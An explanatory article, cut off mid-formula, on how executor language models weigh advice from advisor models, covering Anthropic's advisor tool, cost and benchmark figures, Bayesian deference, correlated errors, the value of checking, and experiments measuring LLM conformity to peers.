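# How AI models learn how much to trust an advisor model

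## Advisors, executors and deference

An advisor model is an AI model that gives suggestions to another model, the executor, while the executor carries out a task. The executor reads the advice, makes the final decision and produces the result, and the advisor takes no action of its own. Papers also call the executor the student, agent, judge, generator or receiver, and some that study several advisors at once call the advisors peers. Developers use the arrangement mostly to save money, because a cheap model does most of the work and consults an expensive one only at a few difficult points.

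The advice is sometimes wrong, so the executor needs a way to decide how much to rely on it. Deference is how far the executor's final decision moves toward the advisor's suggestion. An executor will copy the advisor's mistakes if it defers too readily and waste good advice if it defers too little. Developers can try to set the level of deference with written instructions or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts at a task turn out.

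### A run with Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic's classes of Claude models, in rising order of capability and price, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. On 9 April 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets one Claude model consult another. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Sonnet or Haiku as the executor and Opus as the advisor. This reverses a common design in which a large model splits up a job and hands the pieces to smaller ones.

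Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, gives the example of a developer who asks a Sonnet model, the executor, to write a "worker pool" in Go, a program that shares out jobs among several workers and shuts down without losing any. The request lists the tools the executor may use, including the advisor. The executor starts the task and chooses when to call the advisor, using a call that is itself empty. Anthropic's servers assemble the advisor's input from the developer's standing instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. To ask a specific question, the executor must write it in that turn before making the call.

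The advisor then reads the transcript under separate instructions from Anthropic. It has no tools, so it cannot open files or run tests. After reasoning, it typically writes 400 to 700 tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one). In the example, it recommends a way of coordinating the workers and warns that the program must shut down by closing the input first, then waiting for the running jobs to finish. In other cases, the advice may be a correction or a signal to stop. The server discards the advisor's reasoning and passes only the advice to the executor, which then writes the program. If the consultation fails, for example because the advisor is overloaded, the executor receives an error code and continues without the advice.

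The executor therefore has to judge the advice without the reasoning behind it. When Opus 5.5 is the advisor, Anthropic encrypts the advice so that the executor receives it in plain text but the developer cannot read it. An Opus 4.8 advisor returns text the developer can read, which makes it easier to check what the executor did with each suggestion.

Anthropic also restricts which models can advise which. The advisor must be at least as capable as the executor, and no weaker than Sonnet 4.6. The ranking depends on capability, not class. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, Sonnet 5.5 can advise the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Haiku 5.5 but not Haiku 4.5 can act as an advisor. A generally stronger advisor can still be wrong on a particular point. Unlike Anthropic, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lets any model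 advise any other through a tool it launched in June 2026, according to the podcast host Krohn in *Fable 5 as Advisor*.

### Reported gains and costs

At launch, Anthropic reported results for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet with the advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Adding calls to an expensive model can lower the total cost because, with a good early plan, the executor can avoid failed attempts and long conversations. However, Sonnet alone ran with extended reasoning on, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with it off and with special instructions for coding, so some of the change in score and cost may come from those differences.

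The gain for Haiku is larger and easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 hard web-research questions, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. Neither run used extended reasoning or the special instructions. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone, which still scored much higher.

Anthropic later published figures for Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as the advisor on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Krohn gives the results on 482 tasks:

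| Set-up | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | about 75% | $0.75 |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as advisor | 84% | about $1.40 |
| Fable 5 alone | 92% | over $2 |

The executor consulted the advisor about once per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* repeats the company's summary that the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, and Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the pair came within 10% of Fable 5's score at that cost. Both descriptions make the advisor's contribution look somewhat larger than it was, since Sonnet 5 alone already reached about 82% of Fable 5's score. The advice closed roughly half of the remaining gap and nearly doubled the cost.

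Anthropic made all of these measurements itself, on models it has since replaced. The current models are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. According to *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026), a token costs half as much on Sonnet 5.5 as on Opus 5.5, and half as much on Opus 5.5 as on Fable 5.2. A Fable advisor therefore costs four times as much per token as a Sonnet executor, and it has to read the whole transcript at each consultation. Anthropic also notes that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

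### Steering the executor with instructions

Anthropic's documentation suggests prompt wording to control both when an executor consults its advisor and how it follows the advice. Executors tend to consult too rarely on coding tasks, so the company tested a short reminder for those that had not consulted by their second turn. The reminder raised pass rates by about 7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5, made no measurable difference with Sonnet and slightly lowered them with Opus. When the executor would normally have waited until its seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, presumably because the advisor had too little to read. A stricter instruction, which made Haiku consult before changing any file, raised its score by about 7.5 points on a coding test and lowered it by about 4 on a web-browsing test.

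The suggested instruction for handling advice is "Give the advice serious weight." The executor should depart from it if a recommended step fails in practice or if a primary source, such as the file in question, contradicts a specific claim. A passing test that the executor wrote itself does not refute the advice, because the test may not check for the problem the advisor raised. If the executor already has evidence against the advice, it should state the conflict and consult the advisor again rather than quietly change course.

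This guidance is sensible, but its text is the same for every task, and in the results above one wording helped one model and harmed another. The results are also reported as pass rates, which don't separate the good advice an executor used from the bad advice it should have refused.

### Four cases of advice

Separating those effects takes two questions, whether the advice was right and whether the executor followed it.

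| | Executor follows it | Executor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The advice improves the result | Under-deference |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-deference | The executor avoids an error |

An executor over-defers when it follows advice it would have done better to reject, and under-defers when it rejects or ignores advice that would have improved the result. Both definitions depend on what the executor would have done by itself. If its own answer would have been wrong, replacing it with a different wrong answer from the advisor does not change its score. An experimenter therefore usually needs to know the executor's answer both before and after it receives the advice.

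Research on people who use machines describes the same two failures. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace them to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. This distinction carries over well to language models, because an experimenter can observe whether a model's answer changed without settling whether the model trusts anything.

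The table simplifies in two ways. Advice can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out about language model output in general, and a ten-step plan with one bad step fits none of the four cells. The table also sorts cases by who turned out to be right, which the executor may not know when it decides. Suppose an executor is right 90% of the time on some kind of question and its advisor 60% of the time. If the executor has no other information, keeping its own answer is the better policy, even though this will sometimes mean rejecting good advice. A single case of rejected good advice is therefore weak evidence of a bad policy. Judging a policy requires the rates of both over-deference and under-deference over many cases, because an executor can eliminate over-deference by rejecting all advice, or under-deference by following all of it.

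Psychologists had already built a measure of how far people move. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) makes an estimate, sees an estimate from an advisor and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is the share of the distance that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advisor's estimate − first estimate)

If the judge first guesses that a bridge is 100 metres long, the advisor says 200 and the judge settles on 130, the weight is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the judge's first guess equals the advisor's estimate. The formula does not use the bridge's true length, so a weight of 0.3 can be too high with a poor advisor and too low with a good one. Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance between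 them, so the nearest equivalents are whether the executor switched to the advised answer and how much the probability it gives that answer rose.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, called the state, and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. It sometimes receives a numerical reward, and training changes the policy so that future rewards are higher on average.

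For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy is the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, and training changes it by adjusting the model's weights. A call to an advisor is also a string of tokens, so training can make it more or less likely. An attempt (also called an episode, rollout or trajectory) is one complete run from the task to the final answer. Often the only reward is an outcome reward, which depends solely on whether the final result is right. For example, the reward may be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

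Many of the experiments on advice use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the method scores each one against the others:

score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored above zero and lowers it for those below, with a limit on how far the policy can shift in one update. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a problem on which the advisor is wrong. In six it follows the advice and fails, and in two it rejects the advice and passes. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes rejection more likely in similar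 situations. If all eight attempts had failed or all had passed, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that task.

With an outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets the same score, so the method does not pick out the moment when the executor accepted or refused the advice. An executor that follows a bad suggestion and recovers by luck gets the same reward as one that refuses it for a good reason, and only the average over many attempts distinguishes the two cases. The mix of advice in training matters for the same reason. If the advisor is nearly always right, following the advice is rewarded in almost every group, and the executor gets little practice in refusing.

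### Action advising and what training can change

Reinforcement learning had its own work on advice well before language models. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had a trained program, the teacher, watch a beginner learn the same task and suggest actions to it. The teacher could do this only a fixed number of times. They compared four rules for spending that budget:

- Early advising uses it up in the first situations that the student meets.
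- Importance advising saves it for situations where the choice matters, which the teacher measures as the gap between the total reward it expects from the best available action and from the worst.
- Mistake correcting has the student announce its next action, and the teacher speaks up only in important situations where the announced action is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same with a guess at the student's next action in place of an announcement.

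The tests used the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. The student's next move was hard to predict, and in the car task, which has three possible actions, the predictor was right only about half the time. Torrey and Taylor also warned that too much advice could hold back a student that differs greatly from its teacher.

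Later researchers replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) treats giving advice as a task with its own policy. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recounts that in work with neural networks it became more common for the student to ask for advice. Anthropic's tool also works this way, but the students in these experiments took advice in order to learn, and were meant to manage alone afterwards. In Torrey and Taylor's set-up, the student also treated a suggested action as lucky exploration, so the question of whether to believe the teacher hardly arose.

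An executor that keeps its advisor while it works has to decide how much to trust it. Training can change three things: when the executor asks, how far it follows the answer, and what the advisor says. Researchers have trained both executors and separate controllers to decide when to ask. Work on over-deference and under-deference is mainly about how far the executor follows the answer. The advisor can also learn from the executor's results. Chawla's *Advisor Strategy in Agents* describes a Berkeley project that used GRPO to train a small advisor for a model whose own weights stayed fixed.

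## How much weight a suggestion deserves

Judging whether an executor is too deferential or too stubborn requires knowing what an ideal executor would have done with the same information. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, provides that standard. The ideal answer depends on the executor's beliefs before the advice, how often the advisor is right, and which mistakes the advisor makes when it is wrong.

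### Bayes' rule for advice

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write out the rule for a language model that receives a proposed answer from a tool, a user or another model. Let q(y) be the probability that the executor gives to answer y before it sees any advice. Let r be the advisor's reliability, the probability that its answer is right. If the advisor names answer v, then:

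new probability of v ∝ q(v) × r

new probability of any other answer y ∝ q(y) × (1 − r) × n(v, y)

Here n(v, y) is the chance that the advisor suggests v, given that the true answer is y and the advisor is wrong. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The executor calculates the product for every answer, then divides each product by their total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D. The executor favors A with confidence p = 0.6 and splits the remaining 0.4 evenly, so B, C and D get 0.133 each. The advisor is right 80% of the time (r = 0.8) and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, so n is 1/3. If the advisor names B, the product is 0.133 × 0.8 = 0.107 for B, 0.6 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.040 for A, and 0.009 each for C and D. Dividing each product by the total of 0.164 gives the second row below. The third row shows the same calculation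 for an advisor that names A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Advisor names B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Advisor names A | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The executor should switch to B, even though B will still be wrong about one time in three. The advisor is usually wrong less often than that, but here the executor's own doubts about B are also evidence against it.

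The calculation is shorter with odds. The advice multiplies the odds of the named answer against any other by r/(1 − r) × 3, which is 12 in this example. The odds of B against A therefore rise from 2 to 9 to 24 to 9. The factor of 12 does not depend on q, because the starting odds already include the executor's earlier opinion. An executor that trusted the advisor less because B looked unlikely would count that opinion twice. Current models tend to make the opposite error. All nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic gave their earlier opinion less than its full weight.

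### Reliability against confidence

The executor should prefer B to A when B's product is larger, that is, when

(1 − p)/3 × r > p × (1 − r)/3

The thirds cancel, and the inequality simplifies to r > p. The executor should switch exactly when the advisor's reliability exceeds the executor's own confidence. The number of options makes no difference, provided that the executor considers all the other options equally likely and the advisor, when wrong, is equally likely to suggest any of the wrong options.

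If the executor's confidence in A had been 0.9, the same advice would have left A at 0.66 and B at 0.29. The executor should keep its answer, but with much less confidence. An experimenter who recorded only changes of answer would miss this effect.

The same comparison appears in work on "learning to defer", where a classifier either answers a question or hands it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best policy is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on it. The proof needs no assumption about how the expert's errors are distributed, because the system decides whether to hand over the case before it sees the expert's answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that if a second opinion carries a penalty, the expected reduction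 in error has to exceed that penalty. With r = 0.8 and p = 0.6, handing over is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.2 of the value of a correct answer. The same paper finds that the loss from departing from the best rule is proportional to the gap between the two models' chances of error, so misjudging a close call does little harm.

Once an executor has read the advice, whether it should follow it can depend on which answer the advisor named. Suppose the executor initially gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3, C 0.08 and D 0.02. The advice still multiplies the odds of the named answer against A by 12, so the executor should switch if that answer began with more than a twelfth of A's probability, or 0.05. It should follow the advisor to B or C but not to D, although r exceeds p in all three cases. If the advisor names an answer that the executor had nearly ruled out, the advisor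 is probably mistaken.

All of this assumes that p is accurate. One common estimate of a model's confidence is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this estimate with 50 attempts per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. An executor that set p = 0.9 based on such agreement would reject an advisor with r = 0.8 on questions where its own answer was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller check on three later Claude models found the same overconfidence.

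### Shared errors

When the advisor names A, the executor's top choice, the chance that A is right rises from 0.6 to 0.95. Much of that rise comes from the assumption that the advisor's errors are spread evenly, which means that when A is wrong and the advisor is also wrong, it names A only a third of the time.

Suppose instead that whenever A is wrong and the advisor makes a mistake, the advisor names A. The advisor is still right 80% of the time, whichever option is correct. The product for A is still 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, but the products for the other three options now add up to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The probability that A is right is therefore 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. The chance that both models are wrong when they agree has risen from 5% to 14%, even though both are as accurate as before.

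Disagreement also becomes more informative. If this advisor names B, the answer can't be C or D, because the advisor never names B when the answer is one of those. B's probability is then 0.73 instead of 0.65. An executor that accounted for its advisor's tendency to make the same mistakes it does would give less weight to agreement and more to disagreement.

Kawada and Kellis use "coincidence" for this pattern, in which the advisor's wrong answers fall where the executor already has high confidence. They distinguish it from "co-occurrence", in which the advisor is wrong on the same questions as the executor. Both patterns are present if an advisor is always right when A is right, is right on only half of the remaining questions, and names A in all its errors. Its overall reliability is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When this advisor names A, the probability that A is right is now only 0.75,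 while any other answer it names is certain to be right.

Co-occurring errors also limit how accurate any combination of the models can be. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that a system that selects one of its members' answers must fail whenever all the members fail. In the original example, both models are wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of questions, so choosing between their answers can't achieve more than 92% accuracy. With the co-occurring errors just described, both are wrong on 20%, so the maximum falls to 80%, the same accuracy the advisor achieves alone.

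When an executor has many advisors, they are more likely to all be wrong at once than correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen ran 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

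For two models, the correlation does settle the matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider models that judge whether claims are true. If the two accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model makes every error that the stronger one makes.

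Real models share many errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights and corrected for a bias toward answering yes. In some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question on its benchmark picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

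Choosing an advisor from another company gives only modest protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second way of reading the activations. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

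In these experiments, the models answered separately. An advisor that reads the executor's transcript, as Anthropic's does, also sees the executor's reasoning. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

### The value of checking

An executor can often check advice before following or rejecting it, by running a test, opening a file or looking up a source. In the earlier disagreement, the advisor's answer B has a 0.65 probability of being right and the executor's answer A has a 0.24 probability. If a perfect check can tell whether B is right, the executor can give B when it passes and A when it fails. Its chance of success rises from 0.65 without a check to 0.65 + 0.24 = 0.89.

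The check is therefore worth 0.24 of a correct answer. If a correct answer earns a dollar, the executor should pay for the check only when it costs less than 24 cents. A perfect check of A would be worth the same, because it also settles which of the two leading answers to give. A perfect check of C would add only 0.05.

Most real checks can be wrong. If a test gives the right verdict on B 90% of the time, its value drops to 0.15. Below an accuracy of about 73%, the test has no value, because B remains more probable than A even after failing it. The executor would then give the same answer whatever the verdict.

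I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. A decision-maker who checks first can choose the best action for each result, while one who acts now must choose a single action to cover every result the check might have given. Checking first can't do worse on average, because the decision-maker could ignore the result, and it does better if the result might change the choice.

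Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions. The check must be free and must not alter the thing it checks. As an example of a check that does alter it, he cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The decision-maker must also revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

Advice is information, so the theorem applies to it too. An executor that follows Bayes' rule and has accurate beliefs about itself and its advisor cannot lose accuracy on average by reading free advice. Kawada and Kellis use this result to diagnose failures. If consulting an advisor lowers an executor's accuracy, either its beliefs were inaccurate or it combined them badly with the advice.

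Shared errors also make it more useful to check an answer the two models agree on. If they agree on A and the check fails, the executor must guess among three equally likely options, so checking adds little. It adds 0.02 if the advisor's errors are evenly spread and nearly 0.05 if they fall on the answer the executor already prefers. An executor that checks only when its advisor disagrees will miss those cases.

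So far, every wrong answer has been equally harmful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that act on stored information that may be out of date in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* An agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago can reasonably post routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, but an error would do more harm in the second.

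Their analysis carries over to an executor that can act on advice, check it or decline to act. Suppose the advice has the 0.35 chance of being wrong from the example. Declining costs 1 unit, and a check that is right 90% of the time costs 0.1. The best choice then depends on what a wrong action would cost:

| Cost of a wrong action | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 units | Act without checking |
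| About 1.5 to 15 units | Check, and act only if the advice passes |
| Above about 15 units | Decline without checking |

Checking a suggestion stops being useful at the top of the range because too much risk would remain even if the check supported it. The same suggestion from the same advisor can therefore call for any of the three responses.

### Why one trust score is not enough

According to Kawada and Kellis, a single score for an advisor describes the evidence correctly when the advisor spreads its errors evenly. The factor of 12 is such a score. Even then, the executor cannot use the score as a fixed rule for when to defer, because its own confidence varies from question to question.

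Suppose an executor has p = 0.6 on half of its questions and p = 0.9 on the other half, while its advisor has r = 0.8 on all of them. The executor scores 75% if it always keeps its own answer and 80% if it always follows the advisor. It scores 85% if it follows the advisor on the first half and keeps its own answer on the second, which is higher than any rule based only on the advisor can reach.

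Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* to measure how well people handle advice from AI. Their baseline is the score of the better fixed policy, here 80%, and their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, here 85%. They divide any shortfall from the benchmark into "reliance loss", which comes from following the advisor too often or too rarely when the person and the advisor disagree, and "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

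In the example, the ideal executor follows the advisor in 64% of disagreements. An executor that followed it in a random 64% of them would have no reliance loss, but it would score only 78%, less than if it always copied the advisor. To reach the benchmark, it would have to learn to recognize the questions on which its own answer was weak, because raising or lowering its general level of trust could not get it there.

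The distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in studies of people. Teams of a person and an AI often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person relied on the AI too little. But when researchers count the errors, they find many in which the person accepted a wrong suggestion, which looks like relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues argue that such counts mix up how often people follow advice with how well they choose when to follow it.

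The advisor's reliability varies as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) restates the deferral rule so that reliability depends on both the question and the time. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. An average hides such differences. An advisor with an overall reliability of 0.8 might be right 95% of the time on one kind of question and 65% on another, equally common kind. An executor with p = 0.7 should follow the advisor only on the first kind, but if it used the average, it would follow the advisor on both. The executor would have to estimate each reliability from experience, with less evidence for each than for the average.

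If the advisor shares the executor's errors, a single score can't give the right weight for every suggestion, even on one question where r is known exactly. For example, the advisor that always names A when it errs and A is wrong has a reliability of 0.8. When it names A, the odds of A against each alternative should rise by a factor of 4, but when it names B, the odds of B against A should rise by a factor of 12.

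## How much current models defer

Developers who want to train an executor to weigh advice first need to know how much it already defers. Most experiments measuring this adapt a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. In the version for language models, a model answers a question alone, then answers it again after reading the supposed answers of several peer models.

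### Four wrong peers

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran this experiment on 23 models with downloadable weights. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 school, university and professional subjects; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts and offers no options. The second prompt listed scripted answers from up to four "other AI assistants". In most conditions the model had to reply immediately, using a single letter for multiple-choice questions.

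When a model had answered a question correctly on its own, the peers gave a wrong answer. The table shows the share of these correct answers that models changed to the peers' answer, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three give the same wrong answer, one the right answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
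| Four give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four do so and say they are "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four do so and add a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The top row is the closest to an executor with a single advisor. Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models on every dataset. Adding a one-line reason made them slightly more persuasive on average, even though the reason was empty ("It aligns with the standard interpretation"), but on MMLU this held for only 14 models. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence and a claim of certainty as suspicious, but they tested only one wording of each, which is weak support for such a general conclusion.

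Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To limit this effect, the researchers looked only at answers that had not changed when one peer was wrong. With four wrong peers, 14.7% of these answers still changed on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Models vary widely around these averages. On MMLU, four wrong peers led Yi-1.5-34B-Chat to abandon 1.8% of its correct answers and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat to abandon 83.7%. More accurate models tended to yield less (a correlation of −0.64), but the number of parameters a model uses did not predict how much it yielded. Models also yielded more on the subjects they knew less well, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and yielding across the 57 subjects. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that each of twelve models likewise conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The six models that were right at least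 70% of the time when alone conformed in only 10.4% of cases, well below the rate for Asch's participants.

Bayes' rule recommends yielding more when unsure. On SimpleQA, the models alone were right only 9.4% of the time, so four agreeing assistants would often be the better guide. The 71% rate therefore does not establish that the models deferred too much. The prompt did not give the assistants' accuracy, so there is no ideal rate to compare it with.

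### Trading Resistance for Receptivity

When the model had been wrong alone, the four peers named the right answer. This gives each model two scores. Resistance is the share of its correct answers that it keeps when the advice is wrong, and Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when the advice is right. Hussain and Nielbo used both to test five ways of making models less conformist:

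- Devil's Advocate has one peer dissent with a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona tells the model that it is a confident, independent expert.
- Anchored Reconsideration, the researchers' own method, tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right.
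- Reflection tells the model to reconsider the question on its own merits.

The results on MMLU were as follows.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Devil's Advocate | 76.4% | 55.9% |
| Question Distillation | 80.0% | 53.8% |
| Empowered Persona | 79.4% | 50.1% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 79.8% | 48.9% |
| Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% |

Every gain in Resistance came with a loss of Receptivity. Plotted on a graph, the six rows lie close to a falling straight line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the Resistance–Receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation between the points on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. Six points are few for such a fit, but the line also slopes downward within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two datasets, which is more convincing.

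Their explanation is that a model answering immediately has only its own answer and the peers' answer. Right and wrong peers use the same words, so an instruction can change how much weight the model gives all peers but can't help it tell which are right. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the instruction changes how often the model follows advice without improving its choice of when to follow it.

The explanation is slightly too strong, because the executor's confidence in its own answers also varies from question to question. An executor that followed advice only when it was unsure of its own answer could improve on both scores without any outside information. None of the five methods achieved this, including the one designed for it, but other instructions or training might.

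Whether moving along the line raises accuracy depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right alone, and the peers are equally reliable on all of them. When the peers are wrong, Reflection preserves 7.9% of the model's correct answers, which adds 5.9 points of accuracy. When they are right, it loses 15.3% of the possible corrections, which subtracts 3.8 points. The two effects balance when the peers are right about 61% of the time. With a more reliable advisor, including any stronger than the model, Reflection would lower accuracy. In a test that used only wrong peers, it would have looked like an improvement.

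*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found a similar tradeoff in four smaller models. When prompted to reflect and then revise, the models abandoned fewer of their correct answers when six peers were wrong (41.2%, down from 63.9%), but they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when six peers were right (33.4%, down from 52.7%). The paper's main result is that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful changes by only 19. Part of that gap comes from the design, because the mixed group already favored the right answer. Three of its peers gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The questions that a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder.

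### When reasoning first helps

Hussain and Nielbo also tested showing the model its peers' answers and letting it write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answered. Across all of MMLU, this raised Resistance by 2.6 points and Receptivity by 2.2, both small enough to be due to chance. They then divided the subjects into 20 in which a student can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend mostly on recall, such as history and law.

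| Questions | Change in Resistance | Change in Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answer can be derived | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, answer must be recalled | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Deriving an answer gives a model evidence independent of its peers, which it can use to decide whether to switch to their answer or keep its own. This works only if the derivation is usually right. An expert could derive the answers to many GPQA questions, but these models averaged 36.9% on them, and a wrong derivation doesn't help a model tell good advice from bad. SimpleQA questions are about facts that cannot be derived by reasoning. Easier questions do not explain the gain on MMLU, because the models were less accurate on the derivable subjects (66%) than on the others (79%).

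The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the pattern across datasets, which is a reason for caution. A rater who knew only the written criterion agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects, so they seem to have applied it consistently. The estimates are still imprecise, and the gain in Receptivity could be anywhere from 0.4 to 19 points.

Whether a model reasons before or after seeing its peers' answers may also matter. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent complete its derivation first, but in their experiment the model saw the peers' answers before it began. Qu and colleagues had models reason both before and after seeing peers' answers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, but the models also corrected fewer of their own errors, even when all the peers were right. They suggest that a model's written reasoning stays in the conversation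 and commits it to its first answer. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and were presumably worse at derivations than Hussain and Nielbo's, so it is unclear from these two experiments which order is better.

### A law of evidence integration

Kawada and Kellis measured how advice changes the probabilities that twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families assign to possible answers. Their main test is arithmetic. A model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator or a user reports 137. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for 127, 137 and other values before and after the report.

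They summarize the change in a formula, where q(y) is again the probability of answer y before the advice and v is the answer that the advisor names:

new probability of v ∝ q(v)^w × exp(φ)

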